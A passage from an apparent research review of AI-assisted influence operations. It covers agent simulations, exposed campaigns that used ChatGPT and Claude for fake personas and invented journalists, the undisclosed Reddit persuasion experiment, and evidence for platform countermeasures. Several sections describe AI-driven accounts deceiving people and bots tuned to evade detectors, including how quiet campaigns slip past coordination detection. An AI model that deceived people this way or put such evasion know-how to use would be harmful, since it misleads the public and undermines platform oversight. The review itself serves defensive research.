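Content mattered most when agents had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun," the agent reshared it 82 percent of the time. In the same situation, it reshared each of the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, at most 23 percent of the time. On the sparsest network, the gun post therefore jumped from 1.6 percent of agents to about 73 percent, while the others spread gradually. The same agents treated the gun post almost as a simple contagion and the others more like complex ones.

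Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share a post before resharing it themselves. An agent with two sharers among ten contacts reshared at most 1 percent of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it reshared between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Twitter in which people with many connections had more posts competing for their attention, and so were less likely to pass on any one of them. A simulation that used these agents in place of people could make hubs reshare far too readily.

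Repeated chances are another problem. If f(i) is the probability that an agent shares when i of its contacts have done so, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

An agent with a 10 percent chance of reposting a post each time it sees it has a 41 percent chance of reposting it at least once in five viewings. The agents have no memory, so the chance is the same each time. A person who has ignored the post four times has probably decided not to repost it, as the data on repeated reposts on X suggest.

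Baumann and Starnini measured how single agents responded, and could then predict the cascades fairly accurately without querying the model again. This method could help forecast what will spread on platforms where AI agents share content on people's behalf. But the study used one model, one prompt and four posts, and its artificial networks were not divided into communities, so it can't show how a broker would affect cascades.

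### A simulated campaign

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated whole influence campaigns. Three members of the team also co-wrote the *Science* article. Each run had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators on an artificial social platform, all using the model Gemma 4 31B. A manager agent privately guided the operators. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no operators or manager.

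One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Each moved by about 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, relative to the runs without operators. A separate campaign reduced trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. These shifts were too consistent to be due to chance, but small for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians. About half the civilians had at least one recorded interaction with an operator.

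The size of the shifts is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers chose the rule by which opinions changed. When a civilian encountered a post, a model scored the post's persuasiveness and relevance. The software then multiplied the persuasiveness score by settings such as trust in the source and how fast opinions move. Higher settings would have produced larger shifts. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

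The simulation is better suited to comparing campaigns under the same rule, but the published results only compare a campaign with no campaign. Replacing the operators with 1,000 simple bots would show what generative text and coordination add. Moving some accounts from inside communities to positions between them would test brokerage directly.

### What agents can tell us about people

Hashemi and Macy found that AI accounts can form networks that resemble human ones in some respects. But similar networks can arise for different reasons, and influence may work differently in AI networks than in human ones.

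*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, received nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that the network was at or beyond the extremes of the human networks in the comparison. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting core of influential agents. Both findings can hold if attention is concentrated but keeps moving to different agents. Winning over a popular agent would then help only briefly, whereas a popular person may stay popular for years.

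*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that some agents with high betweenness on Moltbook were broadcasters with very many interactions. As with Twitter bots, it is hard to tell whether their high betweenness reflects a special position in the network or just a lot of activity.

Researchers can therefore use simulated agents to show that a mechanism is possible and to find out which assumptions it depends on. Simulations are poor evidence of how large an effect would be among people. The experiments in which AI agents talked to human participants are better evidence of this, although they were small and artificial.

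One useful check would be to show people and agents the same posts, shared by the same numbers of contacts, and compare their responses. If well-connected people were harder to persuade than well-connected agents, simulations like Baumann and Starnini's would probably underestimate how many accounts an operator needs to start a large cascade.

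## What have AI-assisted influence operations achieved?

Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that companies and researchers have exposed got little response from real people. The ones that spread furthest relied mainly on journalists, officials and employees who did not know whom they were helping, and much less on bots. Real campaigns provide evidence of how people respond, which researchers have to assume in a simulation. But outsiders usually learn about a campaign from the company that caught it, which sees only part of what happened.

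### Rating how far a campaign spreads

OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on a scale that Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020. Nimmo investigated influence operations at the research firm Graphika and later joined OpenAI. His scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the content got |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
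| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it included a call for violence |

The first three categories partly reflect brokerage, since content can rise from Category 1 only by reaching a new community or platform. But audience size has little effect on the category. A post that ten million people see in two communities on one platform is Category 2, while a newspaper article that 200 people read can be Category 4.

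Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. A high rating is therefore evidence that content crossed between communities, but not that it changed anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for campaigns that aim to go viral but less well for others. A campaign that quietly befriended ten parliamentary aides would probably be rated Category 1 unless the aides visibly acted on what they heard.

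### AI-driven accounts among real users

Early uses of generative models were modest. OpenAI's 2024 report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* describes campaigns that used its models to write comments and articles, invent account biographies, fix code and translate text.

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that was one of the first AI-driven botnets researchers documented. The accounts appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency and some dubious websites. Yang and Menczer found them because some had posted the model's refusals, including the statement that an AI had written them. The accounts followed each other closely and often replied to and reshared each other's posts, so much of their activity stayed inside the network. The study is good evidence of how the bots behaved but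 doesn't show how many people paid attention to them.

A commercial service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 was more sophisticated. It ran more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The service used Anthropic's model Claude to write for the personas and to decide when each one should comment on, like or reshare a real user's post. This case is the closest one here to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast, although people still ran the service.

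Anthropic reported that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or at least about a hundred per persona. That is a lot of contact, but people may not notice when a bot likes their posts. None of the content went viral, though Anthropic thought the operators wanted lasting relationships more than virality. If so, the lack of a large cascade is weak evidence that the operation failed.

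The strongest sign that AI-driven accounts can persuade people in a real community comes from an experiment on Reddit. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users publicly award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

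The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment. Some accounts claimed identities relevant to the argument, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. When the moderators revealed the study in April 2025, they objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm, that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be.

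The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The moderators seem right about consent. A study of whether people can detect impostors may need some deception, but it doesn't need an account that poses as a rape survivor. The decision not to publish makes the result harder to check. The researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI comments, and users of this forum are unusually willing to say they have changed their minds.

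If the result is roughly right, the accounts persuaded people but did not act as brokers. They changed minds one at a time in a single forum, and there is no evidence that the people they persuaded took the arguments elsewhere. This would place them in Category 1 on the Breakout Scale.

### A Russian campaign in Latin America

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that spread much further. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 and the Iranian one Category 4, and that few of the campaigns it tracks rate above Category 2. The Russian campaign was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

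OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark". Much of it aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and its most successful story spread from Peru to Poland. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose followers killed many Poles during the Second World War, and Russian propaganda uses him to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that the operators reported receiving photographs from some schools.

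OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press and that a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them, but the operators are the only source for the events in the schools. If the schools did hold them, the campaign arguably caused "concrete action" and belongs in Category 6, though the schools would have been following a forged instruction rather than responding to a story that had spread.

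Other fakes reached officials. Johnson describes a false recording in which a water company employee in Bolivia appeared to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied this. In Ecuador, the operators spread a false recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. An official denial is fairly good evidence that a rumour has spread beyond the accounts that started it, but weaker evidence that people believed it. The denial may also bring the rumour to people who had not heard it.

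The campaign also had a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Operators using the invented name Mia Clark hired, paid and directed local researchers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have worked in good faith and written much of the centre's material themselves. Lautman says the centre produced more than 60 articles.

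OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined another, much less convincing Russian front, the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles sampled from its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT users in Russia generated posts to promote the site, but most got few views. Its associated Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

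The Russian successes in Latin America that Johnson and Lautman describe in detail came from forged emails and recordings, not from the centre's articles, so hiring real researchers may not be why the rating rose from 3 to 5. The centre may have been an attempt to build credibility that had not yet produced results.

Generative AI also did less here than the campaign's Category 5 rating might suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, though Antoniuk reports that they used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

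### Invented journalists with real editors

AI had a more direct role in the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen small and medium outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by one invented writer, Ervin B. Hoskins, warning Americans about the consequences of the war. Similar articles under his name appeared in Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos.

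The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign placed six or seven a month. The average outlet ran about eight in total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that more appeared after the war began in 2026, when editors presumably wanted more articles about Iran. Exposure may not have hindered the campaign much. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name of another invented writer, Michael Harrison, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

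One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, so a single editor's approval could give an operator access to a large audience. Matching that number would take about 20,000 automated accounts, assuming that each has 100 followers, as in the calculation about adding more accounts, and that their followers don't overlap.

But most followers of an outlet won't see any given article, and Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some of the places that ran them are also only loosely "mainstream media". The Daily Kos articles appeared in its community section, where, as on social media, staff do not review posts before publication.

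The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. Comparing the two is more informative than comparing unrelated campaigns because the same group produced both with the same tools. The difference suggests that getting past an editor helped the articles spread, though the operators may also have put much more work into them. It doesn't show that the articles persuaded more people.

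Polished English probably did help persuade editors to publish the articles. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A direct test would be to send editors the same articles with and without the polishing and compare how many they accept. Without such a test, it is hard to know how many of the 100 articles the campaign would have placed without the polishing.

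### People as the brokers

In these campaigns, the links between communities were mostly people. Suppose an operator wants the gardeners to believe a false story about the cyclists. A bot like Max would need months to earn the gardeners' trust, but the operator could instead send the story to the editor of their newsletter, whom they already trust. If the editor prints it, she is the broker. Gould and Fernandez call this type of broker a gatekeeper, someone who brings outside material into their own group.

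The editor can also refuse, unlike a bot with a fixed trigger. A campaign that depends on people needs only a few of them to be careless, but it fails with those who check.

Eady and colleagues found that ordinary users' retweets accounted for most of the exposure to Russia's accounts in 2016. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer whose content criticised the United States. If the encouragement works, the influencer's followers receive more of that content without seeing any of the fake accounts. In summarising his scale, Nimmo also stresses how much journalists, policymakers and celebrities can help a campaign reach new audiences.

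According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. In OpenAI's view, campaigns that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if "further" means a higher category, because getting into the mainstream media puts a campaign in Category 4, while a campaign that stays on social media normally cannot get above Category 3. Comparing the number of readers would avoid this problem.

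The go-betweens in the two October campaigns were also mostly unwitting. The schools, reporters and researchers held the broker positions, but the operators decided what some of them would pass on.

### Large removals, few details

In August 2026, X said it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. X acknowledged that this was a legitimate debate, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that real data support many of the concerns.

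TechRadar also lists what X left out, including who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached and what the other 199,800 or so were doing. The number of suspensions is unclear, because X said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy but did not say that it had suspended all 200,000.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* had described a similar campaign in June, in which ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, generated comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The similar themes suggest a connection, but neither company has shown that the same people ran both campaigns.

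In October, three weeks before the American midterm elections, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reports that X did not say how many were linked to each country. The statement she quotes also gives no figures for reach and does not mention generative AI, so we may learn nothing about AI-driven campaigns from these accounts.

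The number of accounts is a poor guide to what an influence operation achieved. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026), who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She gives the example of six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84 percent) got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so an average would hide how uneven the results were.

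Outside researchers could calculate those figures because Twitter had given them the posts. DiResta explains that platforms can see login patterns and device information that researchers can't, while researchers can follow a campaign across several platforms. Technical data might show that accounts operated from China without showing whether the government directed them. If X released the posts from its two removals, researchers could at least check how many people responded.

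### What companies don't catch

*On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) observed that the impact of influence operations is hard to evaluate precisely, and that most of what people know about them comes from social media companies' data. AI companies are now a second source, but they see only campaigns that use their own models. They can't see an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

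The campaigns that investigators catch may also be unusually weak. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. None of the careless ones reach real communities, but half of the careful ones do, so the true success rate is 10 percent. If investigators catch half of the careless campaigns and a tenth of the careful ones, they will have 42 cases, of which about one succeeded, for an apparent success rate of about 2 percent.

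Fox8's operators exposed the network by posting the model's refusals, which a careful operator would have deleted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that detection is also difficult because much suspicious activity looks the same as ordinary work, such as translating a text or creating a website.

Detection can also be biased toward successful campaigns, because a fake that causes a scandal attracts journalists and fact-checkers, who may then lead investigators to the operators. If investigators in the example caught all ten successful campaigns and the same proportions of the rest, they would have 51 cases, and the success rate would appear to be 20 percent. The published cases alone can't show which bias is stronger. The higher ratings in August and October 2026 could therefore mean that campaigns are improving, or that OpenAI is getting better at finding the effective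 ones.

Those who report on impact also have reasons to slant their findings. OpenAI looks vigilant when it announces serious threats, but it also benefits from concluding that its models only made some of the work easier. OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies, which include X, build data centres, so they have an interest in linking China to the opposition to data centres. These interests don't make their findings false, but they are a good reason to want to see the underlying posts.

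Operators usually want to look successful. OpenAI warned that the operators of Dark Clark took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value." OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a contractor, who may also have wanted to look successful to a client.

Some of the missing evidence should be easy to get. The dozen outlets that published the Iranian articles probably have records of how many people opened each one and how long they stayed. Comparing those figures with the figures for articles by genuine freelancers on the same subject would show whether the campaign's articles attracted readers. Finding out whether the readers changed their minds would take a survey or an experiment.

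## Which platform countermeasures have evidence behind them?

Platforms can detect and remove automated accounts, slow down sharing, label accounts or posts, or check that users are real people. The evidence is strongest for measures that act on posts regardless of who shares them. Detectors are still unreliable at identifying the most capable bots, and no study discussed here has tested whether removing a bot helps more when the bot bridges communities.

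The table grades each measure by the best evidence for it.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main result | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-driven accounts | Tests on labelled accounts | Excellent on bots from 2023, near chance on bots that adapt | People wrongly flagged |
| Detecting coordination | Tests with planted campaigns | Loud campaigns found, quiet ones missed | Errors fall mostly on certain communities |
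| Removing accounts | Natural experiment | Less misinformation, by an unknown amount | Lost accounts and contacts |
| Limiting reshares | Field experiment | People saw less political news, but their opinions did not measurably change | People knew less about the news |
| Labelling bots | Natural experiment | Fewer comments, but no fewer likes or retweets | Honest bot operators lose engagement |
| Community Notes | Natural experiments | About 61% less spread once a note appears | Few, though notes can be wrong |
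| Combining measures | Simulation based on real data | Much more effective than single measures | The costs add up |
| Checking identity | Proposal | No measured effect | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion |

### Detecting AI-driven accounts

A classifier scores each account for how likely it is to be a bot. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on real Reddit and Telegram messages paired with AI imitations of the same users. They then tested the classifiers on fox8, a ChatGPT botnet that researchers found in 2023. When the best classifier averaged its scores over all of an account's posts, it ranked a random bot above a random person 99 percent of the time. With single posts, the figure was 72 percent.

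Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that Fox8 is an easy test. Its accounts used older models, and researchers had found them because they gave themselves away. In the team's own data, text from the larger of two models was harder to detect, and the classifiers did much worse in Chinese than in the other 16 languages. The team writes that nobody should use its classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

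Even a perfect detector of AI text could mistake a person for a bot, because some people use a chatbot to improve their English but still decide what to post and whom to answer. Adding evidence about behaviour should help, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) is one attempt to combine it with evidence from text.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using data from a five-day experiment with 225 people and 80 bots on a purpose-built social media platform. The bots had learned by trial and error to gain influence without triggering a detector. Detectors trained on older data classified between 39 and 56 percent of accounts correctly, which is about as good as guessing, since about half the accounts in this comparison were bots.

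Combined reports from the human participants were right 65 percent of the time. But this figure gives more weight to participants who turned out to be accurate on the same accounts, which a platform could not know in advance. Counting every report equally gives 58 percent, barely better than the best detector. Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, so a larger crowd might do better.

The detectors improved after the researchers retrained them on labelled accounts from the experiment, and the F1 score of one rose from 0.56 to 0.72. Combining human reports with AI predictions worked better than either alone. A platform that quickly confirms a few accounts in a new campaign may therefore be able to find many of the others, at least until the operator changes tactics.

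User reports seem most useful for deciding which accounts to check. Of the accounts that participants reported once, 47 percent were bots, compared with six of the seven accounts that they reported four times. However, nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots.

### Detecting coordinated campaigns

An account that looks human on its own may still resemble other accounts too closely. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well detectors find groups of such accounts. They added AI-written campaigns to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaigns.

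Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting each worked on only some of the campaigns. A detector that compares the meaning of posts found every loud campaign almost perfectly, even when half of its channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It did much worse on quiet campaigns, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

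For the hardest campaign, catching eight of the ten planted channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 percent of the genuine ones. With 195 genuine channels, that would be about 32 false flags, so four out of every five flagged channels would be genuine.

These errors were also uneven across groups of channels. The detector flagged about 30 percent of the channels on alternative geopolitics and 29 percent of those that compile open-source intelligence, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, so the percentages are unreliable. But channels that relay the same sources naturally resemble each other, so coordination detectors may be especially likely to flag genuine brokers, which relay material between groups.

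Detectors may also mistake people whom a campaign has persuaded for part of the campaign. In a simulation where AI agents played genuine channels, 15 of these channels repeated a campaign's story, and the detector flagged 11 of them. It also flagged about half of the other genuine channels, so the result suggests but does not establish that channels repeating the story are more likely to be flagged.

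### Removing accounts

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suddenly removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the effects in a panel of more than 500,000 users. They compared followers of the removed accounts with users who had not followed any of them. Misinformation from the removed accounts fell, and their followers also shared less of it.

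The effect on followers suggests that removing an account can also reduce the misinformation other people pass on, as removing a broker should. Users mostly kept sharing other news at the same rate, so misinformation did not fall just because they tweeted less. But the researchers could not estimate the size of the effect, because the attack happened at the same time. Many other people who had shared misinformation also left Twitter voluntarily. And Twitter did not choose the accounts for being automated, so the result may not hold for bots.

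Tech Policy Press notes that earlier research on removals gave contradictory results, and that banned users may move to other platforms. Operators can also open new accounts. X had suspended nearly all of the Chinese-language spam accounts described earlier, but their network still started more than 100,000 large cascades.

Suspended users can open new accounts more easily than they can regain their followers. In *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016), Berger and Perez tracked English-speaking supporters of the Islamic State who kept returning under new names, and found that repeated suspensions shrank these users' networks. Removal should therefore do more harm to a broker that depends on its followers than to a spam account that depends on volume. It is still unclear how quickly an AI-driven account could rebuild a following.

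Other users can also take the place of removed accounts. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2024 model by Truong and colleagues to match roughly 820,000 Italian-language tweets and retweets about vaccines. They identified the five worst spreaders of low-quality posts in networks of 50,000 users and removed them in two ways.

Deleting the five accounts from a finished simulation cut the proportion of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. Banning them while the simulation was running cut it by only 5.9 points, about a fifth less, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. When the five accounts were chosen another way, banning them cut it by about an eighth less than deleting them afterward. Researchers who delete accounts from old data, as Shao and colleagues did, miss this change in what users reshare.

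Even so, a reduction of six points from banning one user in 10,000 is impressive. It depends on a few users causing most of the problem, as in the Italian data. The five worst spreaders there accounted for about 65 percent of low-quality reshares the day after the cut-off and about 40 percent four months later. A campaign that spread its posts over thousands of accounts would be much harder to disrupt this way.

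### How to misread a fall in bot activity

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres run by the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian accounts in communities that support Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views in total. If the claims had been true, the strikes would have been a useful natural experiment in removing bots.

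Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that the evidence behind these countermeasures was mostly a chart of automated traffic from Yandex's network. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. It stops when Yandex goes offline, and it is not evidence about social media accounts.

Graphika counted 40,365 posts by accounts in AfD-related communities on 11 October, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 it counted a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent, so even a fall of 30 percent would not have been unusual.

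Graphika's figures are good evidence that the strikes did not silence these communities. They can't show whether the communities contained Russian accounts, since an operator could have used computers elsewhere. Similarly, a platform's announcement that activity fell after it removed some bots is weak evidence that the removal worked, unless there is a record of how much activity normally varies and, preferably, a comparison group.

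### Limits on resharing and posting

A platform can limit how often accounts reshare without deciding which ones are bots. This would remove a bot's simplest advantage as a broker, its ability to pass on everything. Suppose Max is a bot that reshares all 1,000 gardening posts that appear each day. A limit of 50 reshares a day would reduce Max to one post in 20, the same rate as an ordinary broker in the earlier example.

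The operator could respond to a limit by running 20 accounts, or by choosing the 50 posts most likely to interest cyclists. A generative model would help choose the posts, so a limit would probably work better against simple bots than against AI-driven accounts.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the best evidence on resharing, a field experiment on Facebook during the 2020 American election. For three months, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, but their political opinions did not measurably change.

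The experiment is strong evidence that reshares affect what people see, and a reason not to assume that less sharing means fewer changed minds. But it altered only some people's feeds, so it can't show what would happen if nobody on the platform could reshare. A limit on everyone would also stop posts from gaining momentum.

In 2020, WhatsApp tried a milder limit, letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if others had already forwarded it many times. The company reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 percent, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. Verdolotti and colleagues also cite a simulation in which small obstacles to sharing reduced the spread of misinformation.

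Limits on reposting the same item would barely inconvenience ordinary users, but they would probably achieve little, because repeated reposts on X added few new people to a post's audience.

### Labels for bots and AI content

X lets automated accounts identify themselves with a label (X, *About automated account labels*). *Social Bot Identity Disclosure and User Engagement* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used the introduction of these labels on Twitter as a natural experiment. Labelled bots received fewer comments but no fewer likes or retweets.

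A label may therefore stop people from talking to a bot without stopping them from spreading its posts. Labels would then hinder an AI-driven account that persuades people in conversation more than a bot that passes on links.

The operators who volunteer for labels aren't the ones most people worry about. According to X's *The secret world of good bots*, Twitter began its trial of labels with ten developers and 532 bots, and one artist had made about 500 of them. People may react differently to a label on a political account.

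A platform could instead label suspected bots without their consent. *Use of bot and content flags to limit the spread of misinformation*, an experiment with 299 Americans, found that people thought less of tweets flagged as coming from bots and containing misinformation. The effect was weaker among people who often used social media. Participants reported their attitudes and likely engagement, which is weaker evidence than what they actually share. Errors in bot detection would also carry over to the labels, and a person publicly mislabeled as a bot might find it hard to prove otherwise.

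Copenhagen Business School reports that labels on AI-generated posts reduce engagement, especially with emotional posts. Labels could therefore make an AI-driven account less effective, but they would also penalise someone who used AI to edit a sincere post about a bereavement.

### Community Notes

Community Notes on X have the best evidence behind them of any measure already in wide use. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction publicly if enough volunteers with different political views rate it as helpful. The system works the same way whether a bot, a person or a newspaper wrote the post.

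The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* covers 237,180 cascades with more than 431 million reposts. Community notes reduced a post's later spread by an average of 61.2 percent. Their main weakness is that they often arrive after a post has gone viral. ISD, a disinformation research organisation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note.

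If a post has already received 80 percent of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the rest by 61.2 percent reduces the total by only 12 percent. Many posts never get a note. In ISD's sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10 percent received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. If 10 percent of all false posts received a note, each note reduced a post's total reposts by 12 percent, and all the posts were equally popular, notes would reduce their total spread by about 1 percent.

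Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. They raise the likelihood of deletion by 94.3 percent according to the Giessen summary, and by 32 percent according to the University of Rochester. The Rochester researchers compared posts with public notes to posts whose notes stayed private. This is probably the fairer test of the effect of making a note public, because someone had thought both kinds of post worth correcting.

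However, *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) tracked authors' daily follower counts for 21 days around each post and found no meaningful decline after a note. A bot that bridges two communities would therefore still connect them when it next posts.

AI may help shorten the delay. X began allowing AI accounts to write notes in late 2025, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* studied the first seven months. The institute's summary of that research, *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, reports that the AI writers did better than the human ones. But people still rate the notes, so AI can reduce only the time it takes to write them.

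An operator would presumably respond by trying to influence the ratings. The requirement for agreement across political lines should make that harder, because outvoting everyone else would not be enough. It may also delay notes on the most divisive subjects.

### Combining several measures

Two weak measures can stop a cascade that neither would stop alone. Suppose each reshare leads to 1.2 more on average, so a post keeps spreading. A measure that cuts resharing by 10 percent reduces that to 1.08, and the post still spreads. A second measure of the same strength reduces it to 0.97, and the post eventually dies out.

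In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) applied a model of viral spread to 10.5 million tweets about false claims during the 2020 American election. They found that commonly proposed measures were unlikely to work alone but could substantially reduce misinformation when combined.

This evidence comes from simulations, and the measures may overlap in practice. If a note and a prompt to read the article first both stop the same cautious people, using them together adds little. Combining measures also means that no single one has to be severe, so a platform can rely less on bans.

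### Identity and personhood checks

Checking that each account belongs to a different real person would limit how many accounts an operator could run, however well a model wrote, because each account would need another person. This is still a proposal, and its effect on influence operations has not been measured.

Schroeder and colleagues think stronger proof of identity is among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but not a complete solution. Millions of people online have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the checks periodically, and charging small fees.

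A fee would deter some operators much more than others. At $5 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a year. But in the earlier calculation, about 12 accounts were enough to make a complex contagion spread through a community, and those would cost $720 a year. The fee could also exclude people in poor countries, while a government agency could easily afford it.

The checks would also miss human brokers, such as the local researchers whom the Russian campaign hired in Latin America or an editor who prints a false story in good faith.

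### Should platforms target bridging accounts?

When a platform can't investigate every suspected account, it could start with those that connect communities. In the gardening example, banning Max would separate the gardeners from the cyclists. If Nora had the same links as Max, ordinary news would still pass through her after the ban. But something that people adopt only after hearing it from two sources would no longer cross, because Finn and Gwen would hear it only from Nora. Removing one member of a team of brokers may therefore disrupt a complex contagion much more than a simple one.

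None of the simulations tests this strategy directly. Puri, Hassler and colleagues (2024), in *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling*, built a model of about 10,000 Twitter users around a viral post about a vaccine conspiracy theory. They simulated the spread of the post, ranked users by how many others each had caused to share it, and reran the simulation with up to 1,000 of the top users blocked. Blocking more accounts steeply reduced the number of users who shared the post.

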